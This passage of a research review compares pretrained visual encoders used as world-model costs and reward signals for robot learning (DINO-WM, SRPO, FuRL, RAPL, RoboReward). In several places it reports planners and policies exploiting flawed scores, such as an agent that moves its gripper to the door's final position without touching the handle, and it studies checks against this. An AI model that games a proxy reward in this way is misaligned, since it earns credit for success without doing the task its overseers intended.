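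The frozen encoder did not cause this error. When Tian and colleagues measured the planning cost on the simulator's actual outcomes, it rose as the plans got worse. Of the thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner they tested, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. Four of the seven used pretrained DINOv2 features, all on Wall. On Push-T and PointMaze, DINO-WM with the cross-entropy method lost none, which fits the small gap that Agrawal and colleagues found in PointMaze.

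A longer search can also help. In Zhang and Li's experiments, moving from a small search to the full one raised the success rate of a single JEPA-WM plan on Push-T from 12.5% to 67.4%. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, found a small effect in the other direction with LeWorldModel. With 4, 8 and 12 updates to one planning decision, the planner succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases. But all the changes in outcome occurred in a single scene, and Chen leaves open whether the world model, the distance or later decisions caused them.

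Theory also gives a reason to expect exploitable errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks the worse policy higher in at least one pair, and proves that this is nearly unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The proof doesn't show whether a particular search will find such a pair.

### Checking a plan against its own prediction

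The predicted cost can't reveal these bad plans, since the planner has already made it low. Standard tests for unfamiliar predictions also did little better than guessing, because the predicted endings looked realistic. Tian and colleagues instead check whether the actions fit the predicted embeddings. A small network looks at two consecutive predictions and estimates the total movement of the five actions between them. If the planned actions total 10 units and the network estimates 4, the squared mismatch is 36. The planner adds this squared mismatch, scaled, to the cost.

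The check raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model, and increased planning time by only 0.2%. It brought no significant gain for planners that rarely lost solved problems, and some did worse. For example, DINO-WM's success in PointMaze fell from 100% to 92%. Before adding a penalty, developers would therefore benefit from measuring how often a longer search loses solved problems.

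Replanning can make this exploitation hard to see. The usual test on Wall stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans deteriorate, and lets the agent plan again from a new camera image. In this test, the standard planner reached 88% within two plans, compared with 89% with the check.

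## Experiments that change the encoder or its training

A score can mislead an agent because of the encoder or because of how the encoder's output is converted into a score. Experiments that change the features while keeping the task fixed help separate these causes. Most measure task success, meaning whether a policy or planner that uses the score completes the task. Others measure agreement, meaning whether the score matches a ground-truth reward on recordings. Very few measure whether agents exploit one encoder's score more than another's.

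### Patches, pixels and video features

To compare encoders for DINO-WM, Zhou and colleagues trained world models on DINOv2's grid of patch vectors, on DINOv2's single summary vector, and on single vectors from R3M and from a network trained to classify photographs. Each planner then minimized the distance to the goal in its own latent space. In the simple PointMaze task, all of them reached nearly every goal. On tasks that need more precise control, such as Push-T, the patch grid did much better than any single vector.

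The most informative comparison is between DINOv2's grid and its summary vector, because both come from the same pretrained network. Preserving spatial information evidently mattered a great deal. However, the experiment measured only task success, and changing the features changed both the world model's predictions and the distance, so the result doesn't show which of the two improved.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, used latent distance as a reward for failed attempts. Their policy is a version of OpenVLA, a large network that turns images and instructions into robot actions. After training on one demonstration per task, it succeeded in 48.9% of attempts on LIBERO. Reinforcement learning then improved it. In each round, the simulator decides which attempts succeeded, and these earn a reward of 1. For each failure $i$, the program embeds the whole video with V-JEPA 2 and finds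 the squared distance $d_i$ to the nearest typical success from that round. The reward is

$$g_i=\phi\!\left(\frac{d_i-\bar d}{\sigma_d}\right),$$

where $\bar d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances over all failures. The function $\phi$ gives a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for closer attempts. Doubling every distance would leave the rewards unchanged, so the method avoids the problem that latent distances have no physical unit.

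Fei and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with raw pixels and with ImageBind, an encoder for images and several other kinds of data. They used 700 recorded successes, selected for steady progress, and 300 failures.

| Features | Correlation with frame order in successes | Gap between successes and failures, in standard deviations | Difference between the two sets of scores (Jensen–Shannon) |
|---|---|---|---|
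| Pixels | 0.125 | 2.1 | 0.548 |
| ImageBind | 0.957 | 18.1 | 0.408 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.998 | 188.8 | 0.572 |

A signal that tracked only elapsed time would get a perfect score in the first column, so the other two columns are better evidence. V-JEPA 2 is far ahead in one of them and barely ahead of pixels in the other.

In the training runs, policies learned slowly with the pixel reward. They learned faster at first with ImageBind but stopped improving at about 85% success. V-JEPA 2 outperformed both. However, the pixel reward used only the final frame, so comparing it with the other two doesn't isolate the effect of the features.

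Average success reached 99.2% with V-JEPA 2, compared with 96.9% and 98.0% for two other methods that used only the simulator's success signal and started from different policies. Good features therefore seem to have helped mainly by making learning faster. In Fei and colleagues' direct comparison with a success-only reward, the speed advantage was largest on long tasks.

### A small network on top of frozen features

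A plain distance can hide information that the features contain, as Singh found with positions in TwoRoom. One remedy is to train a small network, called a head, to predict the reward from the features. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) did this with a frozen DINOv3 encoder of only 21 million parameters and a frozen text encoder. The head receives the patch vectors from two camera images and the embedding of the instruction, and outputs one score.

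The training data came from 24 simulated tasks with hand-written rewards, and included both expert and random behaviour. For two states with predicted scores $s_0$ and $s_1$, the loss is

$$\ell=\log\left(1+e^{-y(s_0-s_1)/\tau}\right),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the first state has the higher true reward and −1 if the second does. With $\tau=2$, the value they used, a pair in the right order by 4 points costs about 0.13, and the same pair in the wrong order costs about 2.13. The head therefore learns the order of states and is free to choose its own scale.

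On new recordings of the training tasks, the head put more than 80% of pairs in the right order when their true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 of the full range. Accuracy fell for larger differences. Krack and colleagues attribute this to moments such as an object slipping from the gripper, when the picture hardly changes but the reward drops sharply.

The head, which was trained to score opening a drawer, also did worse when tested on closing one. Its accuracy on pairs fell from 0.93 to 0.51, which is about chance. Part of the drop comes from the test, because the true reward for closing is almost always zero during random behaviour. On expert attempts, the rank correlation fell only from 0.94 to 0.72.

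These results concern agreement. Krack and colleagues also trained policies on eight of the training tasks, but they kept the simulator's success signal as the main reward. The head's score $\phi$ only added a bonus for improvement:

$$F_t=\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t).$$

Like rewards for reducing latent distance, these bonuses cancel over an episode of $T$ steps except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t=\gamma^T\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0).$$

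With a discount factor of 0.99 and 500 steps, $\gamma^T$ is less than 0.01. An agent that stays in a state with a falsely high score therefore gains almost nothing overall, although the bonus can still mislead it early in training. Most of the tasks needed either this bonus or the hand-written dense reward, since agents trained on the success signal alone solved only some of them. No agent solved the assembly task with any of the rewards.

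The experiment supports the idea that a simple readout of frozen features can recover a detailed reward. It doesn't show that DINOv3 is better than other encoders, because Krack and colleagues didn't test any others. It also doesn't show that the reward would work without the success signal.

### Adapting the features while the agent learns

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, adapted an embedding-similarity reward during reinforcement learning. They froze LIV and trained two small networks, $f_I$ and $f_L$, on top of its image and text embeddings. If $E_I$ and $E_L$ are LIV's two encoders, $o$ the camera image and $l$ the instruction, the agent's reward is

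$$r=r_{\text{success}}+0.05\,\cos\big(f_L(E_L(l)),\,f_I(E_I(o))\big),$$

where $r_{\text{success}}$ is 1 when the simulator confirms success and 0 otherwise. The small networks learn from pairs of images. An image from a successful attempt should have a higher similarity than one from a failed attempt, and a later image in a success should have a higher similarity than an earlier one. Until the first success, the program ranks images by their distance to a goal image.

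A misleading similarity can prevent that first success. FuRL therefore lets a second agent, trained only on the success signal, take turns controlling the robot within an episode, which is called relay. The table shows average success on ten Meta-World tasks and on one of them, opening a drawer, over five training runs each.

| Reward and exploration | Ten tasks | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0% | 0% |
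| Success signal only | 37% | 20% |
| Success signal and LIV similarity | 28% | 0% |
| The same, with relay | 54% | 40% |
| FuRL without a goal image | 70% | 80% |
| FuRL | 76% | 80% |

Adding the unadapted similarity to the success signal gave worse results than the success signal alone. The 54% and 76% versions both include relay, so the difference between them isolates the effect of the adaptation. The method also reached 70% with CLIP in place of LIV.

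Fu and colleagues also ran FuRL without the pretrained representation. This version did worse than the full method but better than training on the success signal alone. Pretraining therefore helped, but some of the benefit came from the adaptation and relay. FuRL depends on a simulator that can recognize success, and each pair of small networks is used for only one task.

### Features that match a person's preferences

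Some goals concern how the robot does a task as well as the result. In one simulated task from *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a robot arm must push two objects into a goal area, and the user wants it to push them together instead of one at a time. The final images may look alike either way.

Their method, RAPL, adapts the encoder using rankings of videos. Suppose the user prefers video $i$ to $j$, and $j$ to $k$. Training then raises

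$$P=\frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)}+e^{-d(i,k)}},$$

where $d$ is the distance between two videos in latent space. This moves the best video closer to the second best than to the worst.

To turn the adapted features into a reward, RAPL compares the robot's video with a preferred demonstration. It matches the frames of the two videos so that every frame carries the same total weight and the overall mismatch is as small as possible. Each robot frame then earns

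$$r_t=-\sum_{t'}c_{t,t'}\,\mu_{t,t'},$$

where $c_{t,t'}$ is the mismatch between robot frame $t$ and demonstration frame $t'$, and $\mu_{t,t'}$ is the weight of that match. This is a form of embedding-similarity reward with a demonstration as the goal.

The researchers changed the encoder and kept this formula, the learning algorithm and the policy's inputs fixed. They also tried predicting the reward directly from the same 150 ranked sets of three videos. The results for pushing two objects together were as follows.

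| Source of the reward | Correlation with the true reward | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| RAPL features | 0.59 | About 70% |
| Reward predicted directly from the rankings | 0.38 | About 10% or less |
| MVP, further trained on images of the task | 0.19 | About 10% or less |
| R3M | 0.03 | About 10% or less |
| ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet photographs | −0.09 | About 10% or less |
| MVP, pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images | −0.10 | About 10% or less |

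RAPL starts from the same ImageNet-trained network as the fifth row and adjusts only its last layer, so the large difference in success came from a small change to the features. Policies trained with RAPL did about as well as those trained on the true reward. With only 25 ranked sets, success was still about 45%.

Rankings alone were not enough, since the directly predicted reward failed with the same data. General training on images of the scene was not enough either, presumably because the encoder learned what the scene looks like but not which differences the user cared about.

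The test favours RAPL. Its rankings came from a simulated user who applied the true reward, so RAPL's encoder had information about the measure of success that the general encoders lacked. The results suggest that general features did not capture this preference by themselves, and that a modest number of labels corrected them.

In a later version, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the reward from 20 rankings by real people. They then used that reward to generate many more rankings and tuned a real robot arm's policies on them. One task was to pick up a bag of chips by its edges without crushing the contents. They report needing a fifth as many human rankings as before.

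### Robot-trained models against general ones

Developers of trained reward models adapt a general model once, on many tasks, hoping users won't have to. RoboReward allows a fairly clean comparison because Lee and colleagues froze the part of Qwen3-VL that processes images and trained only the later layers. On their human-checked test set, the 8-billion-parameter model's average error fell from 0.892 to 0.665 on the five-grade scale. The image features didn't change, so the improvement came from how the later layers used them.

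Training a general model on robot data can make it less accurate if the failures in that data cover too narrow a range. The 4-billion-parameter model's error was 1.032 before any robot training. It rose to 1.450 after training on natural failures from one robot platform and only successes from the other datasets. Adding mismatched instructions and shortened videos to the training data reduced the error to 0.845.

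Lee and colleagues also used the reward models to train a real robot arm, with 20 test trials per result.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, prompted | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B, trained | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |

This is evidence about task success, and the difference on the monkey task is too large to be due to chance. However, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 differs from RoboReward in design as well as training, and Google had already trained it to reason about robots. The result doesn't contradict the strong performance of newer prompted models on recorded video, which came after Lee and colleagues' experiments.

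*DenseReward* (2026) reports a similar gap in agreement. Its robot-trained model had an average error of 0.081 in predicting progress, compared with 0.289 and 0.293 for two general Qwen3-VL models. The larger general model was no better than the smaller one.

The policy gains in the Robometer paper come from real-robot experiments that compared Robometer with RoboReward. Both were trained on robot data, so the gains show the value of one training method over another. In a more relevant test, Liang and colleagues replaced Robometer's pretrained model with a network of 500 million parameters and trained it on the same data with the same progress and preference losses. The score for ranking failed, mediocre and successful attempts fell from 0.64 to 0.01, where 0 is chance. The replacement was smaller and had a different design, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference.

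Broad robot training also gave Robometer a better starting point for specialization. After training on a new dataset of robot failures, Robometer reached a ranking score of 0.80, while plain Qwen3-VL reached only 0.10.

In Liang and colleagues' tests on two simulated tasks, policies learned faster when trained with versions of the reward model that ranked attempts better. With the best version, they needed between a quarter and a half as many samples as with the success signal alone.

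### When a random code works as well as a perfect one

*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where better goal features made almost no difference, whereas the experiments so far suggest that they lead to better agents. A simulated four-legged robot had to reach a given place in a maze, using a policy trained on a fixed set of recordings. The policy received descriptions of the robot's state and the goal.

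One promising way to describe a goal is by its distance in steps from many landmarks. The researchers calculated these distances exactly from the map, then replaced them with a fixed list of 256 random numbers for each cell of the maze, so that the list identified the cell but contained no information about where it was.

| Description of the goal in antmaze-large | Success |
|---|---|
| Distances learned from the recordings | 32.2% |
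| Exact distances | 30.0% |
| Random numbers | 31.9% |

The random code did as well as the exact one. Success was 39.6 percentage points higher when Sakib and colleagues added the same random code to the description of the robot's own position rather than to the goal side. Adding sine and cosine functions of the robot's coordinates, which requires no map, raised success from 32.2% to 83.9%.

The policy apparently needed to identify its goal and distinguish between nearby positions of the robot. Training on the recordings could then teach it what to do in each case. But the goal description did matter in some settings. In a smaller maze with a different algorithm, exact distances raised success by 19.5 points. And once the robot's own position was easy to distinguish, the learned goal description beat raw goal coordinates, 83.9% to 71.0%.

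This result has limited bearing on pretrained visual goals because the goal code was an input to the policy, not to the reward. Training rewarded the policy for actually reaching the goal, so a meaningless code could not change what counted as success, whereas in an embedding-based reward the code determines it.

The distance between two lists of 256 independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 is typically about 22.6, give or take 1. A reward of minus this distance would be about −22.6 everywhere except at the goal, with only small random variations, so it would not guide the agent toward the goal.

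A random table also has no entry for a new photograph. An encoder has to give similar embeddings to two pictures of the same open drawer in different light, and this is a large part of why it is pretrained. In Sakib and colleagues' mazes, the program already had each goal's cell location.

The finding is still a useful warning about experiments that use the same visual features for the goal, the reward and the policy's observations. If a better encoder raises success in such an experiment, the gain may come from more informative observations of the current state. RAPL's experiments avoid this problem by giving every policy the simulator's state and using the visual features only for the reward. Sakib and colleagues did not test images, and their method for describing the robot's position did not help with manipulation.

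### Resistance to exploitation

The table shows what the main comparisons measured. It includes the experiment described earlier in which a real arm learned to move a bowl using rewards from Robometer and RoboReward.

| Comparison | Kind of score | Task success | Agreement | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM's encoders | Latent distance cost | Yes | No | No |
| SRPO | Latent distance, used as a reward | Yes | Yes | No |
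| Rewarding DINO | Trained head on frozen features | Yes | Yes | No |
| FuRL | Embedding similarity with a success signal | Yes | One recording | One example |
| RAPL | Embedding similarity to a demonstration | Yes | Yes | No |
| RoboReward and Gemini | Trained and prompted reward models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robometer and RoboReward with the bowl | Trained reward models | Yes | Yes | False successes counted |

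The bowl experiment shows that changing a reward model's training can affect how much false reward a policy collects, but Robometer's advantage over RoboReward did not extend to the drawer task.

In FuRL's door-opening example, an agent trained with the original LIV similarity moved its gripper to where it would be after opening the door but never touched the handle. With the adapted reward, the agent succeeded in all five runs. This result is encouraging, but relay and the true success signal also helped, and Fu and colleagues did not test the adapted similarity alone.

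A high success rate limits how much exploitation can have occurred. If a policy trained with SRPO succeeds in 99% of attempts, it can't be failing often to collect false reward. But the simulator determines which attempts succeed, so a failure in SRPO can never earn more than a success. Rewarding DINO's bonus cancels over an episode, which gives similar protection. These designs are sensible, but because of this protection they provide little evidence about how well the features would work as the only definition of the goal.

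A direct test would train the same policy against several encoders, increase the optimization pressure in steps, and record the score and true success at each step. It could also include an encoder hardened against adversarial images, which have small pixel changes chosen to fool a network. Developers harden an encoder by searching for the small change that moves an image's embedding the most, then training the encoder to keep the embedding nearly the same despite that change. None of the comparisons above includes an encoder trained this way. Agrawal and colleagues' adversarial training improved planning, but it was applied to the world model, not the encoder.

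Hardening might not help much with the failures that robots actually produce. A robot that opens the wrong drawer changes a large part of the image, and hardening protects only against small changes. It could also do harm in some tasks, because it trains the encoder to ignore small differences like the few pixels that separate a gripper on a handle from one just in front of it.
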